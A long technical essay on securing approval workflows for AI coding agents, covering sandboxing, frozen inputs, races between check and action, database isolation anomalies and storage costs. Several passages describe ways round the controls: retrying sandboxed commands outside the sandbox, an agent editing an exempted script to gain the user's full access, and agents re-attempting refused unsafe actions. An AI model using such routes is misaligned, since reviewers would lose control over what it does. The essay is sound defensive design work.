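An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox's startup time can matter more than how much it slows each command once running. *Sandlock* keeps startup short by having the Linux kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which directories a command may read. A separate supervising process handles only the decisions that depend on what the command does while it runs.

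When a sandboxed program asks to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which copies the address from the program's memory once and checks the copy. The supervisor then makes the connection itself, using that copy and a duplicate of the program's connection handle. Because the kernel never goes back to the program's memory for the address, another thread can't swap it after the check, which is the attack Watson used against Sysjail.

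The supervisor can't start a new program on another program's behalf in this way, so the kernel has to read the arguments from memory again. Sandlock stops every thread and process that could write to that memory before it reads the arguments, and refuses the call if it can't stop them all. It uses the arguments only as a signal to tighten other rules, since a malicious program can rename a forbidden tool.

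Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address throughout the run. It doesn't accept patterns that cover many names, because the supervisor needs specific addresses to check. For an approval, the sandbox starts at 14:20, so the harness would have to look up the address before the prompt and give Sandlock the numeric address.

The harness would also have to grant access to the frozen project but not the live one, because Sandlock's rules apply to file paths, not file contents. If `build.py` then tried to open `/home/ana/project/config.json`, Sandlock would block it, and the script would fail rather than read the wrong address. The sandbox described above would open the frozen version instead.

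Sandlock holds back file changes until the harness commits or discards them, but it doesn't hold back what the program sends over the network. Its designers suggest holding outgoing web requests until someone commits the run, but haven't built this. Holding requests would suit a one-way upload better than a script that needs the server's answer to continue.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command on a laptop-class processor. The paper compares typical start-up times:

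| Method | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail, which build sandboxes from namespaces | 30 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and Linux | 200 ms |
| Docker without root rights | 300 ms |

The designers' own experiments timed only Sandlock and the usual version of Docker, which took about 44 times as long to start. If the harness sandboxes every command, 300 starts take about two seconds with Sandlock and a minute and a half with Docker. A short exchange of messages takes 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor handles the connection.

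Sandlock passed all ten of its designers' tests of whether it blocked or allowed the right operations, and `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran under it without changes. It does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12. It also relies on the kernel being sound, so its designers recommend a virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

### When a strict sandbox gets in the way

Sandboxes can slow or break ordinary work, so people switch them off. In *Local builds too slow with sandboxing* (2017), a developer building a large iPhone app asked whether it was safe to disable Bazel's sandbox by default. The app took 2.5 times as long to build with Bazel as with Apple's tool, and turning the sandbox off removed most of the difference. Bazel's developers had already disabled it by default on Macs by the time the engineer behind the 2025 retrospective joined them. Bazel's documentation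 still suggests turning it off for some build steps that fail to start.

Agent products make similar allowances. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes the same default for another coding agent, which asks the user before running the command directly on the machine.

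Retrying a frozen action outside the sandbox removes the protection. If `deploy.sh` fails at 14:20 because `jq` is missing, and the harness runs it again on the live system, the script finds both `jq` and the public server's address. In Claude Code, a standing rule that allows the command also allows this retry, so the user may not see a second prompt. An approval system should treat the retry as a new action, with its own capture and review.

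Sandboxes can also spare people interruptions, which gives them a reason to keep one on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it could mostly run without approval. Because that benefit came from skipping reviews, it doesn't show how people would react to a strict sandbox around actions they still have to review.

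#### Recording the inputs first

The harness can reduce failures by building the list of permitted files from a trial run instead of having a developer write it. For a repeated task, such as a nightly deployment, the first few runs would find most of the missing tools. The list still needs to be checked before it becomes permanent, because if `build.py` reads a private login key during the trial, automatic recording would add the key to the permitted inputs.

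#### Using an image of the whole machine

A team can also run the action in a frozen copy of the entire machine. The script then rarely fails because a file is missing, but it can read any passwords on the disk. Network access still needs the same limits.

A virtual machine can also fail to start, which makes everything inside it unavailable. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside a virtual machine, and the product was unusable whenever this happened. The developers then moved the agent's main program outside and ran only code inside, so that the agent could still respond and help find the fault. An approval system can likewise keep the prompt and the stored request outside the virtual machine. If the machine fails to start, the harness can then report the error and keep the approved inputs for another attempt.

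#### Matching strictness to the action

Most commands don't need the full treatment. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code compares options from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine, and advises users to choose according to the threats they face. A team could set levels like these:

| Action | Files | Tools | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | Frozen project | Live, read-only | None |
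| Install a package | Frozen project | Frozen | Downloads with a known hash |
| Run `deploy.sh` | Frozen project and home settings | Frozen | One pinned address |

The tests could still run with a changed `python3`, but without a network or access to the live project they can do little harm. Some tools won't fit any level. Docker's command-line program, for example, passes its work to a background service outside the sandbox, so a team may decide to run it on the live system with a separate prompt.

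The agent must not be able to choose the level or lower it after a failure. Anthropic warns that if a user exempts an interpreter or a project script from the sandbox, the agent can edit the file and run it with the user's full access. An exemption for every command that begins with `sh` would include `sh deploy.sh`. When an administrator has made Claude Code's sandbox mandatory, the program ignores exemptions in the project's settings files.

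There is little evidence on where to set the levels. Rashidi's survey found that researchers have almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark. It also found that all the enforcement methods it covered assume the rules are written honestly and don't address mistakes in them. A team can at least record which approved actions fail in the sandbox and which undeclared inputs they tried to read, then correct the list of declared inputs before people start asking for exemptions.

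## Using frozen inputs against a live system that has moved on

An action that runs from a frozen copy takes effect some time after its input files were copied. When `deploy.sh` runs at 14:20, its inputs date from just before 14:00, but the upload reaches the test server as it is at 14:20. In the meantime, the server's owner may have lent it to another team, or an administrator may have withdrawn the user's right to deploy, and the frozen project would not reflect either change.

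If the harness froze every input, it would ignore such changes, but if it froze none, it would send the build to the public server. It therefore has to decide for each input whether the action should get the approved value or the current one.

### Which inputs to freeze and which to read live

Some inputs determine what the action does and so reflect the reviewer's intent, while others protect people and systems when the action takes effect. A developer can tell them apart by asking whether the reviewer would want the action to use the old value or the new one if an input changed before the action ran.

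| Input | Treatment | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Script, settings and programs | Freeze | The action does something nobody reviewed |
| Text and recipients of a message | Freeze | An unreviewed message goes out |
| Amount and payee of a payment | Freeze | The wrong person or sum |
| Permissions and revoked keys | Read live | Someone who has lost access can still act |
| Account balances and quotas | Read live | The action spends money that is no longer there |
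| Locks that other jobs hold | Read live | Two jobs change the same thing at once |
| Whether the job is already done | Read live | The action pays or deploys twice |

A single setting can require both freezing and a live check. The reviewer approved the address in `config.json`, but the machine at that address may no longer be the test server when the action runs. The harness can freeze the address and check the server's identity just before the upload.

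Some values look like ordinary settings but have to be current when the action runs. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) describes an accounting system that puts each receipt in a numbered batch. Suppose an agent asks at 14:00 to record a $40 receipt, and the harness freezes the current batch number, 7. At 14:10 someone closes batch 7 and prints its total. At 14:20 the approved action adds $40 to batch 7, so the printed total is wrong. The harness should have frozen the amount but read the batch number at 14:20.

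### Permissions replayed from a record

Temporal and Cadence are workflow systems, which run jobs that may last for days and have to survive crashes. They record the results of completed steps in a history. After a crash, the system reruns the job's program from the beginning, but returns the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. Temporal's *Side Effects* and Cadence's *Side Effect* describe a function for storing values such as random numbers in this way, because the program could take a different path if a value changed on the second run.

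A permission stored this way can outlive its withdrawal:

1. At 14:00 the workflow uses the function to ask whether the user may deploy, and records the answer, "authorized".
2. The workflow waits for the reviewer.
3. At 14:10 an administrator removes the user's right to deploy.
4. At 14:15 the machine restarts. The workflow runs its program again and gets "authorized" from the history.
5. At 14:20 the reviewer approves, and the deployment goes ahead.

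After a restart, the function reuses the recorded result of the permission check instead of repeating the check. A reply in *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a discussion on Temporal's forum, warns against using the function for permissions for this reason. Moving the check to a separate step of the workflow doesn't help, because Temporal records that result too. The reply recommends checking permissions in the same step that performs the action. That step should obtain a short-lived login credential valid only for this action and send the approved details to the target system, which can refuse the action if those details no longer apply.

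Google's permission service, Zanzibar, has a precise rule for how old an access list it may use. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Cáceres and colleagues give the example of Alice, who removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If Zanzibar checks Bob's access against the old list, Bob can read what Charlie added. Zanzibar therefore issues a timestamp for each version of a document, which the application stores with the document. When someone tries to read the document, the application sends the timestamp back, and Zanzibar checks the reader against a list at least that recent. When someone tries to change the document, Zanzibar checks them against the latest list.

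When an approved action publishes a report at 14:20, the report is new material, so a permission list from 14:00 is too old for it. Checking the current list is fast. Zanzibar, Google's authorization system, answers more than 95% of its checks within 10 milliseconds.

### Checking live facts as the action takes effect

When a live check and the action that follows it are separate steps, the system can change in the short gap between them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with sixteen kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting roles. In one design, a separate service checked permission before the write to the database. When the researchers timed changes to fall within the gap, 9.1% of all decisions led to an unsafe write. With changes at random times, the rate was at most 0.5%. No unsafe writes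 of this kind occurred when a single database statement checked permission and performed the write.

A system can also send the whole action through its checks again after approval. *Right to History* (2026) presents a control program for agents that resubmits an approved action as if it were new, because permissions may have changed while the action waited for approval. Markers on the resubmitted action prevent the program from asking the person to approve it again or counting it twice against the agent's budget.

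The approval itself can go out of date too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid, but someone blocks the vendor before it does so. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval. EffectMatch also marks the approval as used before the action has any effect. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, so a restarted program can't reuse it to mark the invoice as paid again.

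An approval log can't replace these checks. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the material, which policy or which way of carrying out the action Alice had in mind.

### Substitutes for systems that nobody can copy

The harness can copy a project directory, but not a bank's database or a supplier's website. If `build.py` takes product prices from a company database, the harness needs a stand-in for the database as it was at 14:00.

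| Substitute | How it works | Where it departs from the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Database branch | The database service makes a copy-on-write copy, and the action uses that | Changes stay on the branch until someone merges them |
| Read as of a past time | The database keeps old versions of its records and answers as it would have at 14:00 | Old versions eventually disappear, and the action can't change the past |
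| Recorded replies | The harness saves the replies from a trial run and plays them back | It has replies only to requests that the trial made |

A database branch behaves most like the original, since the action can both read and write. But the team can only use one if it controls the database and the database service offers branches. If the real database sends customers an email for each new order, the team has to make sure the branch doesn't.

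*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) explains that a program reading data as of a past time, which the paper calls time travel, never has to wait for programs that are writing new versions. The program will fail if it also tries to update a record that has changed since then. The method covers only one database at a time. If two databases have slightly different clocks, their data as of 14:00 can disagree about an order that moved between them at that moment.

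Recorded replies work for any service, including a web page, but they are the least faithful. A request that contains the current time won't match the recorded one, and the harness should then stop the action instead of contacting the live service. A saved web page may contain a form whose security code has expired. A replayed "payment accepted" response is false because no money has moved.

Sometimes the harness can turn a remote value into a condition. If the reviewer approves a purchase at $80, the harness freezes $80 as the maximum price, checks the current price when it is about to place the order, and goes ahead only if that price is $80 or less.

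### Lost updates

If the action writes files as well as reading old ones, the harness has to bring its results back to a project that other people have been editing.

Suppose `build.py` adds one to a build number in `config.json` each time it runs:

| Time | Live `config.json` | The action's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Test server, build 41 | Test server, build 41 |
| 14:08 | Public server, build 41 | Test server, build 41 |
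| 14:23 | Public server, build 41 | Test server, build 42 |
| 14:24, after the harness copies the file back | Test server, build 42 | Test server, build 42 |

The colleague's edit has disappeared without an error message, and the next public release will go to the test server. Database researchers call this a lost update. Berenson and colleagues illustrate it with a record that holds 100. One program reads 100 and plans to add 30. A second program reads 100, adds 20 and saves 120. The first then saves 130, but the correct total is 150.

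The harness can make this much worse by copying the whole frozen project back, which undoes every edit since 14:00. If the project receives thirty edits in an eight-hour day, there is about a 78% chance that at least one falls within these twenty-four minutes. The harness should write back only the files that the action changed.

Databases can prevent lost updates with snapshot isolation, which Berenson and colleagues defined. Each transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit, reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. When the transaction tries to commit, the database checks whether any other transaction that has committed since then wrote to the same records. If so, the database cancels the transaction that is trying to commit.

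The same rule works for files. The harness writes the action's results back only if nobody else has saved any of the files the action wrote since the snapshot. In the example, the action wrote `config.json` and someone else has saved it since the snapshot, so the harness refuses. If colleagues edit that file about once a day, this happens in about 5% of approvals with a twenty-four-minute gap.

*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) notes that reading from a snapshot prevents several errors other than lost updates, even without a check at the end. For example, a program never finds that a record has vanished between two readings. A frozen project protects an action in the same way. But preventing lost updates requires a check at the time of writing, and a harness that only runs actions from a copy doesn't have one.

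Berenson and colleagues warned that snapshot isolation suits long transactions poorly when many short ones change the same records, because a short one will usually commit first. An action that waits twenty minutes for a person to approve it is a very long transaction by database standards.

### Write skew

Two actions can also break a rule together without writing to the same file or record. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a bank that lets one of a customer's accounts go below zero as long as the total across accounts doesn't. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each, and two agents each ask to withdraw $90, from different accounts:

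| | Account A | Account B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both snapshots at 14:00 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| What the first reviewer expects | −$40 | $50 | $10 |
| What the second reviewer expects | $50 | −$40 | $10 |
| After both withdrawals | −$40 | −$40 | −$80 |

Either withdrawal would be fine alone, but snapshot isolation lets both commit because each changes a different account. This error is called write skew. Ports and Grittner describe the same pattern in a hospital where at least one doctor must be on call. Two transactions each read that Alice and Bob are on call, then one takes Alice off the list and the other takes Bob off, leaving no one on call.

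Two agents might each ask to take a different one of two web servers out of service for an update. Each reviewer sees a snapshot in which the other server is running, and approves. The agents edit separate settings files, one for each server, so the harness finds no conflict.

*TOKI* (2026) measured both errors on PostgreSQL 17.10. At the default setting, which is the weakest, competing writers lost an update in every run. Snapshot isolation prevented all the lost updates but allowed write skew in every run. Only the strictest setting, serializable, prevented both. The experiment forced the transactions to overlap, so it doesn't show how often the errors occur in normal use. Many system designers accept the risk of write skew. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) reports that Amazon's distributed database offers only snapshot isolation, because snapshot isolation cancels fewer transactions.

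Under the serializable setting, the result must match what would have happened if the transactions had run one after another. In the hospital example, the transactions that removed Alice and Bob each read data that didn't include the other's removal, so each would have to come before the other, which is impossible. PostgreSQL tracks what each transaction reads, looks for combinations that could lead to such a contradiction, and cancels one of the transactions. In Ports and Grittner's tests, this reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation.

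An approval system doesn't get this protection automatically. If the harness reads the database in one transaction at 14:00 and writes in another at 14:20, the database treats the two as unrelated. For files, the harness can apply a stricter version of the earlier rule. Let R be the set of files the action read. The harness writes the results back only if U shares no files with W or R. This would catch the conflict between the two servers, because each agent had read the settings file that the other changed. But if the files that `deploy.sh` reads receive thirty edits a day, the harness would refuse to write the results back about 78% of the time instead of 5%.

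Checking the rule itself takes much less work. Just before taking a server out of service, the harness can look up how many are running. It must make the check and the change as one step, or two actions can both pass the check. Ports and Grittner describe another option, creating a dummy record that every transaction subject to the rule must update. Two requests to take a server out of service would then both write to that record, and the ordinary check for conflicting writes would stop the second one.

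Snapshot isolation can also miss stale data when an agent only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested groups of agents running on GPT-4o. One agent read shared data and passed its conclusions to the others without writing anything, so the system never checked whether the data was still current. In 3% of the sessions with such an agent, its decision reached other agents without that check.

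### Refusing, merging, locking or asking again

When the harness finds that someone has changed the live system, it has four options:

| Remedy | Result for `config.json` | Does it catch write skew? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to write | The colleague's edit survives, and build 42 isn't recorded | If it also checks what the action read, or the rule itself |
| Merge three versions | Public server, build 42 | No |
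| Lock the live files | The colleague has to wait | If the lock covers everything the action read |
| Ask the reviewer again | The reviewer decides | If the new prompt shows the change |

#### Refusing

Terraform, a program that sets up servers and networks from a written description, refuses in this way. It can save a plan of its intended changes for someone to review and apply later. Terraform's record of the existing equipment has a serial number that goes up whenever the record changes, and the plan includes a copy of that number. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform won't apply the plan if the two numbers no longer match. The number covers only Terraform's own record, so it doesn't change when someone alters a server by hand.

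For single files, *Resilient Write* (2026) has the agent send the hash of the version it expects to replace, so the software can reject the write if the file has changed.

Zheng and colleagues compared several conditions for refusing, and also included harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field. The table gives results for 3,520 scripted decisions per method:

| When the system refuses | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes | Actions safely completed |
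|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| If anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| If the record has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| If a stated condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking stated conditions is clearly the best of these methods if the list of conditions is complete. The researchers then tried five hazards that weren't on the list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check let all five through in every trial. Checking whether the record had changed caught three of them. The researchers also chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages would differ in real use.

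The harness must record the version number itself, because 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the researchers relied on the number the language model wrote in its request. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

#### Merging

A three-way merge compares the original file with two later versions. The harness already has all three: the frozen file, the action's result and the live file. For each part of the file, it follows these rules:

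- If only one version differs from the original, use that version.
- If both differ from the original in the same way, use the new text.
- If they differ from it in different ways, report a conflict.

In `config.json`, the action changed only the build number and the colleague changed only the address, so the merged file has build 42 and the public server. Git merges text line by line and would report a conflict if the two settings were on neighbouring lines. A merge tool that parses the file's format can merge each setting separately. Some numbers need their own merge rule, such as adding both changes to the original value. In the example from Berenson and colleagues, this rule turns the original 100 into the correct total of 150.

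However, the reviewer never saw the merged file. The changes may each be sensible but wrong in combination. For example, together they could cause the next automatic deployment to send a half-tested build 42 to the public server. The harness can reduce this risk by running the project's tests on the merged files before it saves them.

#### Locking

Locking the files for the whole wait would stop the colleague from working, much as BranchFS does when it makes the parent directory read-only. A lock held only for the final check and write is far less disruptive. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, locking the record this way completed 89.8% of actions safely, more than any other method, because conflicting changes had to wait. The median delay was 0.52 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the condition check.

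#### Asking again

If the reviewer has to decide, the new prompt should show what has changed since the last one. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests making a new plan, saving both as text and comparing the files. A second review should be quicker because there is less to read. If it takes two minutes, there is about a 12% chance that the files `deploy.sh` reads will change again during that time.

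After a refusal, the request may go back to the agent before it reaches a person, and the content of the harness's message affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues refused actions that were no longer safe and recorded how often small language models tried them again. The rate was 48.2% when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. It fell to 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and the current value.

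*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) also gives the agent the current file and a list of the changes along with a refusal. Its system then briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. *CoAgent* (2026) has conflicting work repaired instead of cancelled, because starting again wastes the computing time the agent has already used. If the repair changes what the action does, an approval system has to send the action back to the reviewer.

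### YoloFS and the review of results

In the designs described so far, the user approves an action before it runs. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that reverses this order. The agent runs its command immediately, but YoloFS holds back all its file changes. The user then reviews them and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

The design came out of their 290 reports of misused files, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases and attacks caused damage users couldn't undo. A sandbox that didn't suit the work was one of the causes in 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and users who kept getting prompts to run commands outside the sandbox switched it off. Others let the agent delete project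 files or leak passwords that were inside the sandbox. People tend to report failures, so these numbers don't show how common the problems are.

#### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, not just the project. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and records which path it belongs to. The agent sees the new version, while everyone else still sees the old one. Because YoloFS stores contents and paths separately, renaming a large file changes only the record, whereas a standard overlay has to copy the file.

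After each command, YoloFS creates a restore point and gives the agent a summary of the files that changed. The agent can go back to an earlier point if something looks wrong, but it can't commit its own changes.

Rolling back doesn't help if the agent has already read a secret, so YoloFS controls reads separately. By default, it pauses a program that tries to open something in the user's home directory and asks the user whether to allow access to that path. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.

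#### Tests on hidden side effects and routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and another program deleted source files when it should only have checked the code. The commands ranged from a readable script to compiled programs without source code.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source files to another directory and then deleted the originals. The changes in all 3 were still waiting for the user's review, so none of the 11 commands damaged the real files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and no real users took part, so the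 tests don't show whether a person would have caught the changes that Claude Code accepted.

The researchers also tested 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file:

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

These figures count only the times the agent had to stop for the user, not the final review, where YoloFS puts most of the user's work. Someone who commits a long list of changes without reading it has no more protection than someone who approves every command.

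YoloFS adds little delay. Reads and writes of a large file ran within 2% of normal speed. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

#### Changes to the live files before a commit

When the user reviews an action's results, the action doesn't have to wait for approval before reading its inputs. If an agent runs `build.py` under YoloFS at 14:00, the program reads `config.json` as it is at 14:00. But the user reviews the results later, and the live files can change before then.

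In the earlier example, YoloFS would hold a version of `config.json` with the test server and build 42. The colleague saves the public server's address at 14:08, and the user commits at 14:20. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, a commit replaces the live version with the held one without checking for edits made in the meantime, so the colleague's address would be lost. Their list of changes compares the held files with the live ones, so a user who opens it after 14:08 could notice that the commit would change the address back, but one who read it at 14:05 could not. The researchers leave conflicts between different people's work to other systems. A harness could handle such conflicts by recording the hash of each original file and, when the live file no longer matches, refusing the commit or merging the changes.

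### Emails, payments and uploads

YoloFS can hold back a change to a file because the file stays on a machine it controls. An email leaves that machine, and the sender can't take back what the recipient has read. A payment changes another company's records, and only that company can reverse it. Under YoloFS, as under Sandlock, `deploy.sh` would finish its upload before the user's review.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that makes file changes on a separate copy and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks all of them together against the agent's current permissions, then releases or cancels them. It stopped all 45 test tasks that led to a forbidden result, such as posting a summary of a file that contained a password, before any harm occurred, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

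An outbox has the same drawback as the Sandlock designers' idea of holding web requests. A program that makes a payment usually needs the receipt number before it can continue, and if the system invents a reply, the rest of the program acts on something that hasn't happened. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it or help compensate for it, for example with a correction or a refund.

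A database command falls between these cases, because the database can hold back the command's changes until they are checked. The application specifies the permitted changes in advance. EffectMatch then runs the command in an open transaction and compares the changes it made with the permitted ones. In Zhang and colleagues' example, marking an invoice as paid also set off a database rule that created an unapproved notification, so EffectMatch cancelled both changes. In their comparison on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect result they tested and let all the correct ones through.

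If a payment request to another company goes out but the reply is lost, EffectMatch may never be able to determine whether the money moved. A retry could pay twice, so EffectMatch records the result as unknown and stops any work that depends on it. Some payment services let the sender attach a unique number and ignore a second request with the same number, which makes a retry safe.

For `deploy.sh`, a team can use both orders by splitting the script. Before the prompt, the harness runs `build.py` on a staged copy, in a sandbox without a network connection. At 14:00 the reviewer sees the finished contents of `release/` and the upload address, and the harness freezes both. After approval at 14:20, it checks that the user may still deploy and that the address still belongs to the test server, then uploads the frozen files. If the build is faulty, the team can re-upload the previous one, but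 anyone who has already downloaded the faulty build still has it.

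## Storage and delay while an approval is pending

Capturing an action's inputs takes time, and the captured files take up disk space until the harness deletes them. How much time and space depends heavily on the method. If fifty requests for the 4 GiB project are waiting at once, their frozen copies can take up 20 MB with one method or 215 GB with another.

### A simple cost model

The delay that freezing adds has three parts:

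delay = capture before the prompt + preparation before the run + commit after the run

During preparation, the harness makes a writable copy for the action and starts the sandbox. During the commit, it brings the results back to the live project.

For storage, let n be the number of pending requests. Let oᵢ be the extra data that the system stores because request i is waiting, and let A be whatever it keeps for later audits:

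storage = o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ + A

With a copy-on-write snapshot, oᵢ is the data that programs would otherwise have overwritten or deleted. With a full copy, it is the entire project. Data that several requests share counts only once.

The comparison below makes these assumptions:

- The harness captures 50 requests at 14:00, each covering a whole project of 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB), and nobody has answered any of them by 14:20.
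- Programs overwrite 20 MB of existing data in each project during the wait, always in whole files.
- The files don't compress, and listings and other records take up no space.
- The harness keeps nothing for audits, so A is zero.

The 50 requests may all concern one shared project, or they may come from 50 agents that each have their own copy of the project on the same disk volume. In the second case, we assume each agent has changed a different 20 MB before asking for approval.

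| Method | One shared project | A separate project copy for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy for each request | 215 GB | 215 GB |
| Content-addressed store | 4.3 GB | 5.3 GB |
| LVM snapshot for each request | 1 GB | 50 GB |
| Btrfs or ZFS snapshot for each request | 20 MB | 1 GB |

Btrfs and ZFS store one copy of the overwritten 20 MB, however many snapshots refer to it. The content-addressed store is separate from the live project, so it needs a complete first copy, but after that it adds only files it doesn't already have.

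LVM does much worse with many snapshots. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux saves the old data separately for each snapshot, so with 50 snapshots, the first change to a piece of the disk can cause 50 saves. Each snapshot also covers the whole volume, so with 50 separate project copies, every snapshot keeps the old data from all of them, for a total of 50 × 50 × 20 MB, or 50 GB. The harness can avoid this by taking one snapshot for all the requests that arrive together.

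A copy-on-write snapshot can eventually grow as large as a full copy. Oracle points out that if programs rewrite all the data in a filesystem after a snapshot, the system has to store twice the original amount.

#### How many requests are waiting

The average number of pending requests equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so a few very long waits can account for most of the storage. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, measured how long agents waited for a person's next message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because 1% of the waits lasted more than 13.9 hours. If approvals followed the same pattern, 64 requests an hour would leave about 50 pending on average, compared with one or two if every wait lasted 1.4 minutes.

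Reviews of larger changes take longer. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at people reviewing AI agents' pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes. The median review came 3.9 hours after the request in the reviewers' early period and 13.5 hours after it in their later period.

Audit copies can easily take up more space than pending ones. Suppose a team makes 50 requests a day, each adding 20 MB to a content-addressed store, and keeps everything for 90 days. The audit copies then take up about 90 GB. Full copies would take up about 19 TB.

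### Delays that people notice

We assume that copying 4 GiB takes ten seconds, and that finding and storing recent changes in a content-addressed store takes half a second. A Btrfs snapshot takes a tenth of a second, the upper end of the range Dong and colleagues give.

| Method | Capture before the prompt | Preparation after approval | Preparation during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 10 s | 10 s | No delay after approval |
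| Content-addressed store | 0.5 s, or 10 s the first time | 10 s | No delay after approval |
| Btrfs snapshot | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | No delay after approval |

The full-copy method needs a second copy during preparation because `build.py` writes to the project and the harness must keep the approved version unchanged. A content-addressed store must write the files out to a directory before the script can use them. Committing 20 MB of results would add about 0.05 seconds with any of these methods. Starting the sandbox usually takes less than a third of a second.

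Someone who has left the agent to work probably won't notice if a prompt appears ten seconds later, but they are much more likely to notice a ten-second pause after clicking to approve. The harness can remove that pause by preparing the writable copy and the sandbox while the person decides, without starting the script. Even a wait of 1.4 minutes is long enough for this.

Preparing an action before the person responds wastes work only if they refuse, which is rare for ordinary commands. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

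The harness has to capture the inputs before it shows the approval prompt, but it can take a quick snapshot then and hash the snapshot's files while it waits for an answer. If the approval record has to include the root hash, the harness should not accept an answer until it has finished hashing.

### When a model approves within seconds

A language model now often decides whether to approve an action, instead of a person. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this the default for new Claude Code sessions on some of its plans. When a model decides, a slow capture of the action's inputs takes longer than the decision and adds a noticeable delay.

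In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox and then asks a model whether to keep the result. Taking a snapshot before the command added a median of 0.35 seconds. Removing the snapshot after an approval took 0.015 seconds, and restoring it after a refusal took 0.97 seconds. The model's decision took a median of 3.2 seconds. The other approval models they timed had medians from 0.3 to 3.9 seconds, while a checker that relied mainly on fixed rules took almost no time.

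At 3.2 seconds each, approval decisions add 16 minutes to a session of 300 commands. Making a ten-second copy for each command would add another 50 minutes, but Btrfs snapshots would add only 30 seconds in total. If fixed rules make the decision, nearly all the delay comes from the copy or snapshot.

The approval gap also becomes much shorter. With thirty edits in an eight-hour day, the chance of an edit during a 3.2-second decision is about 0.3%, compared with 71% for a twenty-minute wait. Over 300 decisions, though, the chance of at least one such edit is about 63%. An attacker can also time an edit to land in a gap of a few seconds, so a fast approver doesn't remove the need to freeze the inputs.

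Some requests will still wait for a person. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include a deployment to the public server. A harness therefore needs to capture inputs quickly when the model reviews them, and it needs enough storage to keep the inputs of requests that wait overnight.

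### What happens when space runs out

#### A full LVM snapshot

An LVM snapshot stops working when its store fills up. For a volume that rarely changes, Red Hat suggests a store of 3% to 5% of the volume's size. For a 4 GiB volume, that is 129 to 215 MB, which is more than enough for 20 MB of changes. But LVM allocates this space in advance, so 50 snapshots would take up between 6 and 11 GB. A build that rewrote the whole project would overflow every store.

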